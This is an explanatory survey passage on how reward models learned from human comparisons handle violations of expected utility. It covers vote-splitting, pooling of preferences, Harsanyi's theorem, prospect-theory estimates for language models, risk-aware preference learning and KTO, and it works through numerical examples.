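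Developers also train on comparisons made by language models, and the same caution applies to these. Combining a model's choices under differently worded prompts could create a cycle that no single prompt produces. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) therefore repeats its tests of transitivity with prompt wording and option order held fixed.

Developers can avoid assuming transitivity by using a model that takes two answers together as input and predicts which one people will prefer. The early versions need a lot of computation, though, because ranking K answers takes on the order of K² comparisons.

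### Does a third answer change the choice between two?

When people choose from more than two answers, the usual extension of Bradley–Terry gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(score). This implies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that adding a third answer must not change the ratio of the first two answers' probabilities. Despite the similar name, this principle is different from the independence axiom and doesn't involve lotteries.

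Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, illustrate the problem with guesses about someone's favourite pet. If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, "dog" and "cat" each win half the time. Adding "feline" should split the cat lovers' votes and leave "dog" with half, but a model that scores all three words equally gives each a third.

Xu and colleagues show how this can reverse a learned reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another. In direct comparisons, the first kind wins and gets the higher score. But if every choice includes two answers of the first kind and one of the second, the 60% split evenly between the first two. Each of those is chosen 30% of the time and the other answer 40%, so the less popular kind gets the higher score.

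They also tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, who chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs predicted about 70% of the choices in new pairs. When each training choice instead included three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer, accuracy fell below 50% because the votes for GPT-4 were split among three answers. The experiment used one prompt and no human annotators, but the effect follows from arithmetic, so it should also appear in human choices if people treat similar answers as substitutes.

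Training on pairs avoids this vote-splitting, but a third answer can still affect the scores of the other two. In Xing's example, X scores higher than Y when they are the only answers, but adding comparisons with Z puts Y ahead, even though nobody's preference between X and Y has changed. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a simulation in which a policy trained with RLHF almost always gave the answer that the majority preferred out of two, but switched almost entirely to the other when a third was added. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that adding an exact copy of an answer should not change the learned reward. In Xing's example, a copy of Z would widen Y's lead from about 0.1 to 0.4 points.

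Real votes suggest that similarity affects people's choices even when they compare only two answers. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena. When two models were versions of the same one, the log odds were 1.37 times as large as their scores implied, relative to unrelated models. For models of different sizes from the same generation, they were 1.26 times as large. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. One explanation is that similar answers share most of their features, so people can concentrate on the few that differ. Correcting for the effect of similarity barely changed the overall ranking of models.

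Votes on pairs cannot directly show what happens when a third answer is available, so Bakshi and colleagues gave language-model judges sets of three answers. When they pooled the choices across prompts, a near-copy of an answer (as "feline" is of "cat") took votes mostly from the answer it resembled. Within single prompts, the effect was smaller and was clear for only two of the four judges.

Reward models often learn from pairs of answers by the same system, which are likely to be even more alike than answers from two versions of a model. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that the same effect may occur in reward models, though they have no direct evidence about them. If it does, a one-point gap between two similar answers would reflect a smaller difference in quality than the same gap between two unrelated ones, but training would still count both equally in the average.

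## Do the violations survive when many people's choices are pooled?

Some violations survive pooling, others cancel out, and pooling can create a violation that nobody in the group commits. The result depends on whether people depart from expected utility in the same direction, and on whether one averages their valuations or counts their votes, which are what reward models mostly learn from.

### Averaging what lotteries are worth

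Suppose that everyone in a group follows rank-dependent utility with the same utility function u, but each person i has her own weighting function wᵢ. With the outcomes listed from best to worst, let Pₖ be the chance of getting xₖ or something better, with P₀ = 0. Person i values a lottery at

Vᵢ(L) = sum over k of [wᵢ(Pₖ) − wᵢ(Pₖ₋₁)]u(xₖ)

Everyone multiplies the same utilities, so averaging over people only averages the weights:

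average of Vᵢ(L) = sum over k of [w̄(Pₖ) − w̄(Pₖ₋₁)]u(xₖ), where w̄(p) is the average of the wᵢ(p)

The average valuation therefore follows rank-dependent utility with the average weighting function. Errors cancel if some people overweight a probability by as much as others underweight it, but they remain in the average if everyone errs in the same direction.

Take three people with linear utility. Anna gives probabilities of 20%, 25% and 80% the weights 0.26, 0.30 and 0.70. Ben gives them 0.14, 0.20 and 0.90, and Carla 0.30, 0.34 and 0.60. In the common ratio problem they value the options as follows:

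| | 3,000 for sure | 80% chance of 4,000 | 25% chance of 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3,000 | 2,800 | 900 | 1,040 |
| Ben | 3,000 | 3,600 | 600 | 560 |
| Carla | 3,000 | 2,400 | 1,020 | 1,200 |
| Average of Anna and Ben | 3,000 | 3,200 | 750 | 800 |
| Average of Anna and Carla | 3,000 | 2,600 | 960 | 1,120 |

Anna shows the Allais pattern and Ben shows the reverse. Their weights average exactly 0.20, 0.25 and 0.80, so their average valuation favours the riskier option both times, which is consistent with expected utility. Carla errs in the same direction as Anna, so her and Anna's average valuation still shows the Allais pattern.

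The same algebra applies to splitting. If people share a utility function and each person weights the branches as presented, the average valuation uses the average branch weights, so a splitting effect that most people share will usually remain in the average.

The result fails when utilities differ across people. For a lottery with one prize, the average of wᵢ(p)uᵢ(x) is the average weight times the average utility, plus the covariance between the two across people. Suppose one person gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.3 and has utilities of 1 for $100 and 2 for $400. Another gives it a weight of 0.7 and has utilities of 1 and 4. The average value of a 50% chance of $100 is then 0.50 times the average value of $100 for sure, but for $400 the ratio is 0.57. No single weighting function can produce both ratios. This problem doesn't arise if weights and utilities are uncorrelated across people,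 but there is no guarantee that they are.

Averaging the expected utilities of people who all follow expected utility can't create a violation, because each valuation is a probability-weighted sum and so is their average. Averaging dollar amounts can. Suppose that one person has linear utility and another has square-root utility. For a chance p of winning x, the first would accept px for sure and the second p²x:

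| | 3,000 for sure | 80% chance of 4,000 | 25% chance of 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear utility | 3,000 | 3,200 | 750 | 800 |
| Square-root utility | 3,000 | 2,560 | 188 | 160 |
| Average | 3,000 | 2,880 | 469 | 480 |

The first person ranks the riskier option higher both times and the second ranks the safer one higher both times, but their average prices show the Allais pattern. Developers who collect the amounts people would pay for better answers, as Whitfill and Slocum did, should therefore be careful about averaging those amounts when the answers involve risk.

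### Counting votes

In ordinary preference learning, developers pool many workers' choices and fit one set of scores to match the share of workers who chose each answer in a pair. The percentages in the lottery experiments are the same kind of data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the choices in Birnbaum's 2004 dominance problems put the worse lottery about 0.6 points ahead in the original form and the better one about 2 points ahead after full splitting. If workers chose like these participants, or like those in the 1979 common ratio problem, a reward model trained on their choices to score descriptions of lotteries would reproduce their violations.

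Preferences about the order of events could also survive a vote, since Budescu and Fischer's participants tended to agree in preferring one order for gains and the opposite order for losses. But these preferences might almost vanish from average valuations if order barely changes how much people value a gamble.

A vote can also misrepresent how common violations are. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016), in *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk*, give two examples with imaginary populations who face a pair of Allais-type choices:

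| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe both times | 30% | 40% |
| Risky both times | 30% | 0% |
| Safe, then risky | 40% | 30% |
| Risky, then safe | 0% | 30% |
| Result of the first vote | 70% safe | 70% safe |
| Result of the second vote | 70% risky | 70% safe |

In population 1, 60% of people choose consistently with expected utility, but the majority vote shows the Allais pattern, with the safe option winning the first vote and the risky one winning the second. In population 2, 60% of people violate expected utility, but the majority votes are consistent with it because the two kinds of violation cancel out. If people from population 1 vote in random groups of three, 56.8% of the groups show the Allais pattern. Larger groups show it more often because a 70% majority in the population is less likely to be outvoted by chance in a larger group.

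Population 1 still contains people who violate expected utility. With random noise, the vote can reverse even if nobody's underlying preferences do. Suppose everyone follows expected utility but chooses with logistic noise. For 60% of people, the safe option's expected utility is 2 points higher, and for the other 40%, the risky option's is 16 points higher. Dividing all the probabilities of winning by four also divides these differences in expected utility by four.

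| | Choose the safe option, original problem | Choose the safe option, probabilities divided by four |
|---|---|---|
| People who lean safe (60%) | 88% | 62% |
| People who lean risky (40%) | almost 0% | 2% |
| Everyone | 53% | 38% |

The majority switches from safe to risky because the people who lean safe make mistakes far more often once their gap is divided by four. Those who lean risky start with a much larger gap. They almost never make a mistake in the original problem, and they still make very few after their gap shrinks from 16 points to 4.

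The reversal needs both noise and differences between people. Without noise, each person would choose the same option both times, and the safe share would stay at 60%. If everyone had the same preferences, noise could weaken the majority but not reverse it. The reversal would even pass Echenique and Tserenjigmid's stricter test, although this kind of noise cannot explain the much larger shift in 1979.

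A reward model that scores written advice could learn this reversal exactly, scoring safe advice higher in one problem and risky advice higher in the other. A model that instead assigns rewards to amounts of money has to make the gap between the two options in the second problem a quarter of the gap in the first. With equal numbers of votes on the two problems, the best-fitting gap for the first is about −0.005, so this model would rate the two options almost equally. But the average gap across people is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 16, or −5.2, which strongly favours the risky option. Fitting the votes therefore gives a very different answer from averaging the utilities, even though everyone here follows expected utility.

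### How many people weight probabilities in the same direction?

In *Risk and Rationality*, Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper (2010) found that most people's distortions were similar. If they had been as opposed as Anna's and Ben's, the average would have been close to expected utility. The study covered two Swiss experiments and one Chinese experiment with real gains and losses. It used a mixture model, which sorts people into types and estimates each type's behaviour at the same time. In all three experiments, about 80% of participants weighted probabilities in a curved way consistent with prospect theory, though some much more strongly than others. The other 20% weighted probabilities almost linearly and behaved much like people who maximise expected value. The model assigned nearly everyone to one type with little ambiguity.

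In comparisons across countries, too, people tend to become less willing to take risks for gains as the chance of winning rises, although the strength of this tendency varies by country.

If 20% of people weight probabilities linearly, they are too few to remove the common ratio effect from the average. Suppose the other 80% have Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 weighting function, and everyone has the 1992 utility function. The sure 3,000 then has an average value of 1,148, and the 80% chance of 4,000 has an average value of 955. When both probabilities are divided by four, the values are 324 and 368, so the ranking still reverses. With these parameters, the reversal would disappear only if the linear group made up nearly nine tenths of the population.

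Bruhin and colleagues' types differ in how they weight probabilities, so the 20% figure could include people who violate expected utility in other ways. For example, someone with nearly linear weights could still respond to splitting. In the Basel experiment, which tested for such effects, expected utility was not the best model for anyone.

### Do groups violate expected utility less than individuals?

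Groups violate stochastic dominance less often when their members can explain the mistake to each other, but they show the common ratio effect about as often as individuals, or more often.

Bone, Hey and Suckling (1999), in *Are Groups More (or Less) Consistent Than Individuals?*, asked pairs of people to agree on choices in common ratio problems. The pairs were inconsistent in much the same way as individuals. Choosing in a pair also did not make people more consistent when they later chose alone, with one exception.

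Kuon, Mathauschek and Sadrieh (1999), in *Teams Take the Better Risks*, compared 16 individuals with 16 teams of three, whose members could discuss each decision freely but all had to sign it. In one common ratio series, they chose between a 90% chance of 320 points and a 60% chance of 600, and later between the same prizes with both chances scaled down, first to 30% and 20% and then further. Teams and individuals did not differ detectably in these problems or in preference reversals, where someone chooses one lottery but puts a higher price on the other. The later version by Rockenbach (formerly Kuon), Sadrieh and Mathauschek again concludes that teams comply hardly any better with expected utility. With only 16 decision makers on each side, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

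But teams were less likely than individuals to change their choice when the experimenters described the same final amounts as losses from an initial 500 points instead of as gains. Their choices also had a higher expected value and carried less risk. Kuon and colleagues suggest that teams vote by majority, but let a member veto extra risk that brings no extra expected value.

Neither experiment separates the effect of discussion from the effect of combining votes, but Baillon and colleagues did so with 156 students in sessions of three. Everyone first chose alone. In the second round, some sessions decided by majority, some had to agree unanimously, and the rest continued to choose alone. In the third round, everyone chose alone again. The experimenters also calculated how each session would have voted if its members had repeated their first-round choices.

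| | Allais pattern in the common ratio problems, first round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals both times | 38.5% | 38.7% |
| Majority vote in the second round | 38.9% | 56.2% |
| Unanimous decision in the second round | 45.0% | 58.9% |

The votes calculated from first-round choices and the real group decisions did not differ significantly in how often they showed the pattern. Discussion therefore seems to have mattered little, and the increase came mostly from combining votes. Population 1 in the earlier example shows how this works. In the first round, averaged over problems, 41% of answer pairs were safe then risky, 29% were safe both times and 22% were risky both times. About 70% of first answers were safe and 63% of second answers were risky, so a majority vote tends to give the Allais pattern even though about half of the answer pairs were consistent.

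In the common consequence problems, only 5% of first-round answer pairs showed the Allais pattern and 45% showed the reverse. The riskier option in these problems took probability from the middle prize and split it evenly, or nearly evenly, between the top prize and nothing. Earlier experiments with an even split also tended to find the reverse pattern. Deciding in groups did not reliably make choices more consistent. Unanimous groups chose the risky option both times more often, but the change did not last into the third round.

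The dominance problems gave a different result. One of them offered these two lotteries:

- a 20% chance of €35, a 5% chance of €30, a 15% chance of €5 and otherwise nothing
- a 25% chance of €35, a 10% chance of €10, a 5% chance of €5 and otherwise nothing

The second lottery is better, but the first has two high prizes and only one low one. In the sessions where students later had to agree unanimously, they chose the better lottery 32% of the time in the first round. A majority vote on those choices would have lowered this to 22%, because voting amplifies the more common choice. After discussion, students chose the better lottery 49% of the time, and 50% when they chose alone again.

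Discussion helped only in some groups. In nearly 40% of the groups, someone pointed out that one lottery was at least as good as the other in every respect, and these groups improved much more than people choosing alone. The other groups did not differ clearly from the control group. When workers label answers separately, nobody can explain such a mistake to the rest. Adding more workers would then make the majority choice more certain but not more often correct.

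### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, applies the theorem to reward functions for AI systems. Its conditions are:

- Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
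- The group's preferences satisfy them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is also indifferent (Pareto indifference).

The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. It then follows that the group's value for a lottery L is

V(L) = c + a₁U₁(L) + … + aₙUₙ(L)

where Uᵢ(L) is person i's expected utility and the weights aᵢ are the same for every lottery.

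Consider a group of two people with expected utilities U₁ and U₂. If each person's expected utility is the same for two lotteries, both people are indifferent between them, and by Pareto indifference so is the group. The group's value for a lottery can therefore depend only on U₁ and U₂. If a fair coin decides between lotteries L and M, each person's expected utility for this mixture is halfway between her values for L and M. The group's value is also halfway between its values for L and M, because the group follows expected utility too. The same holds for mixtures in any other proportions, so the group's value must be a weighted sum of U₁ and U₂ plus a constant, since no other function satisfies this condition for every mixture.

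Pareto indifference allows negative weights, which Pitis accepts so that a group can count a sociopath's wishes negatively. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (Hosoya, 2023) shows that positive weights are possible exactly when the group always prefers a lottery that is better for someone and no worse for anyone else.

The theorem does not determine the weights, and votes can easily give bad ones. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, borrow an example about five children. Under one plan, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. The first plan wins by four votes to one, so the Bradley–Terry model would score it about 1.4 points higher. Peitler and Schlag instead set each child's worst possible outcome to 0 and best to 1. If the worst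 outcome for each child is death, an extra toy adds almost nothing to the sum and the cure adds nearly 1.

This method assumes that different people's scaled utilities are comparable. Hosoya proves that if Harsanyi's conditions and a similar set of conditions about strength of feeling both hold in a sufficiently rich society, then utilities that describe choices under risk must also measure how strongly a person feels about an improvement. He takes this as a sign that one of Harsanyi's conditions is stronger than it looks.

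### When people do not follow expected utility

The proof fails if people follow rank-dependent utility, because a fair coin toss between two lotteries is no longer worth the average of the two. The conditions can then contradict each other. Suppose everyone prefers 100 million francs for certain in Allais's first problem and the 10% chance of 500 million in the second. A group that makes the same two choices violates independence, so a group that follows expected utility must overrule at least one of these unanimous preferences. No reward function on final outcomes can avoid this conflict. When people violate independence in opposite directions, as Anna and Ben do, there may be no unanimous preference to overrule.

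Giving up expected utility for the group removes the contradiction. Adding up people's valuations still respects unanimity, whatever theory they follow, because if everyone values one lottery more than another, its total is also higher. But many other rules respect unanimity too, and Harsanyi's theorem no longer gives a reason to prefer adding.

Several extensions relax other conditions but keep independence. In Kurata and Nakamura (2026), *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, a person can have several utility functions and judges one lottery better than another only if all those functions agree. If nobody considers one lottery at least as good as another, the group must not do so either. Kurata and Nakamura prove that under this condition, if everyone ranks some pair of outcomes the same way, then whichever utility function we pick from each person, some weighted sum of the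 picks is one of the group's utility functions. This covers people who are unsure what they prefer, but each utility function still values lotteries by expected utility.

Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, considers a group that almost respects unanimity. If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, the group values the first at most ε below the second. The group's utility is then within ε/2 of a weighted sum of its members' utilities, which is Harsanyi's formula. Small departures from unanimity therefore cause only small departures from the formula, provided that everyone still follows expected utility.

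The assumption of shared probabilities also matters for preference learning, because workers who disagree about a medical answer may disagree about how likely the treatment is to work. Peitler and Schlag cite results by Mongin from the 1990s showing that when people differ in both beliefs and tastes, a group generally can't both respect unanimity and follow expected utility with beliefs of its own.

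Even with shared probabilities, a sum of utilities can lead to inconsistent plans if people discount the future at different rates. Pitis illustrates this with an agent that combines a preference for play, which discounts the future heavily, with a preference for work, which discounts it only slightly. Working every day is worth 3.00, and playing once before working every day is worth 3.20. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same choice and plays again, and if this continues, it plays every day, which is worth only 1.00. With either preference alone, the agent would keep to its plan. Pitis proves that the problem is general when discount rates can differ, and avoids it by letting the reward depend on past events.

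### Do trained models show the same patterns?

Some language models weight probabilities as people do, but others do the opposite. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, gave seven models lottery choices designed to measure the parameters of prospect theory. They asked each question many times and fitted the parameters to the share of answers that favoured the safer option. The theory fitted two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, too poorly for their parameters to mean much.

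The table shows their estimates for the other five and a human benchmark from earlier research. The last column shows the result of applying those estimates to the 1979 common ratio problem, to test whether human-like weighting would be enough to produce the Allais pattern.

| | Exponent of the value function | γ | Predicted choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.670 | 0.685 | safe, then risky |
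| Mistral-7B | 0.534 | 0.577 | safe, then risky |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.429 | 3.645 | safe both times |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.598 | 0.867 | safe both times, narrowly |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.495 | 0.814 | safe both times |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.447 | 2.888 | safe both times |

Three of the models have γ below 1, so they overweight small probabilities, as people do. But with γ = 2.888, a 20% chance gets a weight of only about 1%. Only the Mistral estimates predict the Allais pattern in this problem. These predictions are based on other lotteries, so they don't show what the models would choose if asked about this one directly. Wang and colleagues told GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash to reason step by step but not to calculate expected values, so those two may behave differently in ordinary use.

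Wording also affected the models' choices. Wang and colleagues estimated which probability each model associated with phrases such as "highly likely", then replaced the numbers with the phrases that matched them most closely. The fitted parameters still changed. The models failed to treat similar descriptions alike, but this differs from the splitting effect because a phrase can be vague in a way that a list of branches is not.

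The study can't show whether preference training caused any of these patterns, because all five open models had already been trained to follow instructions and were not compared with versions that had only learned to predict text. That text includes many human decisions about risk, as well as discussions of Allais's problems, so a model could learn human-like choices before preference training begins. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which training after the text-prediction stage shifted a model's prospect theory parameters. That makes an effect of preference training plausible but does not show that pooled human comparisons push models towards human violations.

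These results also don't test a reward model. A direct test would give a reward model both of Allais's problems and both forms of the $96 problem, and check whether the higher score moves from one option to the other. To find the cause, researchers could train several reward models from the same base model on simulated votes. One set of votes could come from people who all weight probabilities like Anna, another from equal numbers of people like Anna and Ben, and a third from the 60–40 population of noisy expected utility maximisers. If the third reward model reversed its ranking and the untrained version did not, pooling would have caused the reversal, since nobody in that population has preferences that violate expected utility.

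## What goes wrong when the learner has the wrong model of risk?

A program that fits rewards to people's choices (the learner) can mistake how people weight probabilities for how much they care about outcomes. If people give extra weight to a small chance of disaster and the learner assumes expected utility, it overestimates how bad they find the disaster. The size of the error depends on the probability, so a reward that fits choices about rare risks will be wrong for common ones.

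### How large is the error?

Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route with some chance of a collision, or a longer route with none. To the customer, a collision is as bad as a delay of 1,000 seconds. She weights probabilities with the 1992 function for losses (parameter 0.69) and, to keep the arithmetic simple, finds every second of delay equally bad. A 1% chance of a collision gets a weight of 0.040, so she accepts a delay of up to 40 seconds to avoid it. A learner that assumes expected utility divides those 40 seconds by 1% and infers that a collision is as bad to her as a delay of 4,000 seconds, about four times the true value.

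| Chance of a collision | Weight | Longest delay she accepts | Collision cost that the learner infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 8 seconds | 8,400 seconds |
| 1% | 0.040 | 40 seconds | 3,970 seconds |
| 5% | 0.111 | 111 seconds | 2,230 seconds |
| 50% | 0.454 | 454 seconds | 908 seconds |
| 90% | 0.775 | 775 seconds | 861 seconds |

The first two rows use probabilities outside the 5% to 95% range in which Tversky and Kahneman claimed a good fit, but the same pattern appears in their data within that range. The median student would have paid $8 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $100, and $84 to avoid a 95% chance. A learner that assumed expected value would infer from the first amount that the $100 loss is as bad as losing $160, and from the second that it is as bad as losing $88.

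No single cost fits all the customer's choices. A cost of 3,970 fits the 40-second delay she would accept to avoid a 1% chance of a collision, but the robot would then delay her by up to 1,985 seconds to avoid a 50% chance, when she would accept only 454. A cost of 908 fits her choice at 50%, but the robot would then accept a delay of only 9 seconds to avoid the 1% chance. More data from both situations does not help. If the learner minimises the squared error in the two delays, it settles on a cost of about 909, because errors in the 50% case are much larger in seconds. The delay it accepts to avoid the 1% chance is then less than a quarter of what she would accept.

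How she thinks of the two routes also matters. If she expects to take the longer route, she sees the short one as a 99% chance of saving time and a 1% chance of a collision. Because losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, she wants the short route only if it saves at least 98 seconds. The learner would then infer a collision cost of about 9,700.

### A simulated robot among pedestrians

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the consequences of this mismatch in a simulation. A robot among pedestrians could take one of seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. Pedestrians could respond in different ways, so the researchers simulated each action 50 times in each scene. They recorded the robot's progress, the smoothness of its path, its closest distance to a pedestrian, how far pedestrians had to deviate, and the number of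 collisions. The true reward was a weighted sum of these five features, with weights of 0.30 on progress and −0.25 on collisions.

Simulated teachers then chose between pairs of actions with Bradley–Terry noise. One teacher valued actions by expected utility. Two others used cumulative prospect theory, one with the 1992 parameters and one with stronger distortions, including counting losses three times as much as gains. One learner assumed expected utility and estimated only the five reward weights. The other estimated the parameters of cumulative prospect theory along with the weights.

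Each learner did better when its model of risk matched the teacher's. Tung and colleagues measured action regret, the difference in value between the action the teacher would take in a new scene and the action the learner would take. With the prospect theory teachers, the prospect theory learner's regret fell steadily as it saw more comparisons, while the expected utility learner's regret stayed higher. With the expected utility teacher, the expected utility learner had the lowest regret. The researchers attribute this to the prospect theory learner's extra parameters, which gave it flexibility it did not need.

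No people took part, and each learner's model had exactly the right form for one kind of teacher. Real people may not match either kind. For example, the choices of a teacher who followed TAX would depend on how the experimenter splits the outcomes.

Two details also make the simulation a loose guide to rare accidents. The teachers used a different weighting formula, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ), with parameters that Tversky and Kahneman had estimated for their own. A 1% chance of a loss gets a weight of 0.057 from the milder teacher and 0.117 from the stronger one, compared with 0.040 under Tversky and Kahneman's formula. Both teachers therefore overweight rare losses more than the 1992 estimates imply, which probably makes the expected utility learner look worse. The samples are also small. A collision with a 1% chance never occurs in about 60% of sets of 50 runs, and when it does occur, its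 observed frequency is at least 2%.

Tung and colleagues suggest that the expected utility learner distorts the reward weights, while the prospect theory learner can separate them from risk attitudes. Low regret alone doesn't establish this, because a learner that overestimates the penalty for collisions and underestimates how heavily people weight small probabilities can still pick the right actions. Comparing the learned reward weights with the five true ones would test the claim directly.

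### Evidence from human drivers

Earlier research on this problem mostly used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward or cost function from people's actions instead of their comparisons. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives a method for recovering an agent's risk preferences and demonstrates it in a simple grid world and a model of ride-sharing passengers. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, point out two weaknesses of this approach: researchers must choose the risk measure and the form of the utility function in advance, and the program must solve a demanding planning problem each time it adjusts its estimates.

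Singh and colleagues instead assume that a person considers a set of possible probability distributions and judges each action by its average cost under the worst of them. The learner estimates this set. A person whose set contains only the true distribution is risk neutral, while one whose set contains every distribution considers only each action's worst possible outcome.

They tested the method on ten people in a driving simulator. Each person followed another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the car ahead had a 30% chance each of accelerating, braking or doing nothing, and a 10% chance of changing lanes. The learner trained on one minute of driving, then predicted another minute.

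One highly cautious driver stayed an average of about six car lengths behind the lead car. The risk-sensitive model's prediction errors for this driver were about 22% smaller than those of a model that assumed risk neutrality. The learner inferred that the driver gave extra weight to the chance that the lead car would brake. Singh and colleagues report that, across the experiment, their model described people's driving more accurately, especially when a collision was possible.

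This is evidence that a better model of risk can improve predictions of what people do, but it is weaker evidence about what they value, because nobody knows the drivers' true preferences to check the model against. The experimenters also did not tell the drivers the probabilities, so a driver may have kept her distance because she overestimated how common braking was.

A learner that allows for caution can still assume the wrong kind. A standard measure in this family, conditional value at risk, averages the costs over the worst share of cases. If that share is 25%, a 1% chance of a collision gets a weight of 0.04, the same weight the delivery customer gives it. But a 50% chance gets a weight of 1, because every case in the worst quarter is a collision. A learner with this model would fit her choices about rare collisions but expect her to treat a 50% chance of a collision as a certainty.

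### Which comparisons separate utility from weighting?

To separate how bad the customer finds an outcome from the weight they give its probability, the learner needs comparisons that change the outcomes while the probabilities stay fixed. Suppose it knows only that the customer accepts a delay of up to 40 seconds to avoid a 1% chance of a collision. It can then work out only the product of how bad a collision is and the weight on 1%. The customer might find a collision as bad as a 4,000-second delay and give the 1% chance a weight of 0.01, or find it as bad as a 1,000-second delay and give that chance a weight of 0.04.

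Even after adding the 50% question, the learner can fit expected utility to her answers if it stops assuming that every second of delay is equally bad. She accepts a 454-second delay on that question, and no constant disutility per second fits both answers. Both fit if a 454-second delay is 50 times as bad as a 40-second one, which is the case if disutility rises with the delay to the power of about 1.6. Some curve will fit however many probabilities the learner asks about, as long as every question compares a sure delay with a chance of the same collision.

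Two questions about delays alone can expose the difference:

- What delay x₁ makes a coin flip between x₁ and no delay as bad as a sure delay of 60 seconds?
- What delay x₂ makes a coin flip between x₂ and no delay as bad as a coin flip between x₁ and 60 seconds?

Let c(x) be the cost of a delay x, with c(0) = 0, and let W be the weight on the longer delay in a coin flip. The answers imply

W·c(x₁) = c(60)

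W·c(x₂) = W·c(x₁) + (1 − W)·c(60)

Subtracting W·c(60) from both sides of the first equation, and W·c(x₁) from both sides of the second, gives

W[c(x₁) − c(60)] = (1 − W)·c(60)

W[c(x₂) − c(x₁)] = (1 − W)·c(60)

The right-hand sides are the same, so the step from 60 to x₁ adds as much cost as the step from x₁ to x₂, whatever W is. The customer answers x₁ = 132 and x₂ = 204 seconds. Both steps are 72 seconds, so her cost of delay is linear. Someone who follows expected utility, with a cost that grows as the 1.6 power of the delay, would answer 92 and 119 seconds, making the first step 32 seconds and the second 27.

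Her first answer gives a weight of 60/132, or 0.454, on a 50% chance. With that weight, the 454 seconds she accepts to avoid an even chance of a collision imply that she considers a collision as bad as a 1,000-second delay. The 40 seconds she accepts to avoid a 1% chance then imply a weight of 0.04 on that chance. These calculations assume that she uses the same weights for delays and collisions. They also use only two-outcome lotteries, so the weights may not carry over to lotteries with more outcomes.

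Lazzati and Metelli (2024) prove in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* that observing a person's behaviour in one environment generally identifies her utility function only in part, and that observing her in several environments reduces this ambiguity. But their model represents risk attitudes through the utility function, so it does not represent probability weighting separately.

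### The cost in data

A learner that estimates more parameters needs more comparisons. Suppose some number of comparisons lets a learner estimate the delay a person would accept to avoid a 50% chance of a collision, with a 10% random error. A learner that assumes expected utility doubles that delay to get the delay that is as bad as a sure collision. A learner that allows for probability weighting must instead divide it by an estimate of the weight the person gives to a 50% chance, which has its own error. If the weight is equally hard to estimate, keeping the final error at 10% takes twice as many comparisons of each kind, or four times as many in total.

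With little data, the wrong model can therefore be the better choice. In the 50% case, expected utility underestimates the cost by only 9%, so its typical total error is about 13%. The weighting model has an error of about 20% with the same number of comparisons split between the two questions. The two models become equally accurate with nearly four times as many comparisons. In the 1% case, expected utility overestimates the cost by almost 300%, so even a rough estimate of the weight is an improvement.

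Choosing questions well can make a person's attitude to risk easier to learn. In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the learner looked for situations likely to reveal something new about an expert's set of probability distributions. In the experiments, its estimates converged faster and varied less than without this selection. For preference learning, this would mean deliberately asking about both rare and common risks, instead of using whichever comparisons happen to come up.

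### Does KTO model people's attitudes to risk?

Some methods for training language models also use prospect theory, but they use it to shape the training objective and don't measure anyone's attitude to risk. The best known is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO* as an alternative to direct preference optimization (DPO). KTO needs only a label for whether an answer is desirable, not a comparison between two answers.

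The method treats the change in an answer's probability during training as a gain or loss. For an answer y to a prompt x, let

r = log(probability of y under the current policy / probability of y under the starting policy)

and let z₀ be the average of r over the answers that the current policy would give, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy. The value of the answer is

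v = λ_D·σ(β(r − z₀)) if the answer is desirable

v = λ_U·σ(β(z₀ − r)) if it is undesirable

and training minimises the average of λ − v, where λ is λ_D or λ_U depending on the label. Suppose that β is 0.1, both λs are 1, z₀ is 2 and training has raised r to 10. The loss is then 0.31 if the answer is desirable and 0.69 if it is not.

| | Prospect theory (1992) | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | An amount of money | The log probability ratio r |
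| Reference point | Usually what the person has now | z₀ |
| Value curve | Power function with exponent 0.88 | Logistic function |
| Loss aversion | Losses count 2.25 times as much | None by default (λ_D = λ_U = 1) |
| Probability weighting | Yes | None |

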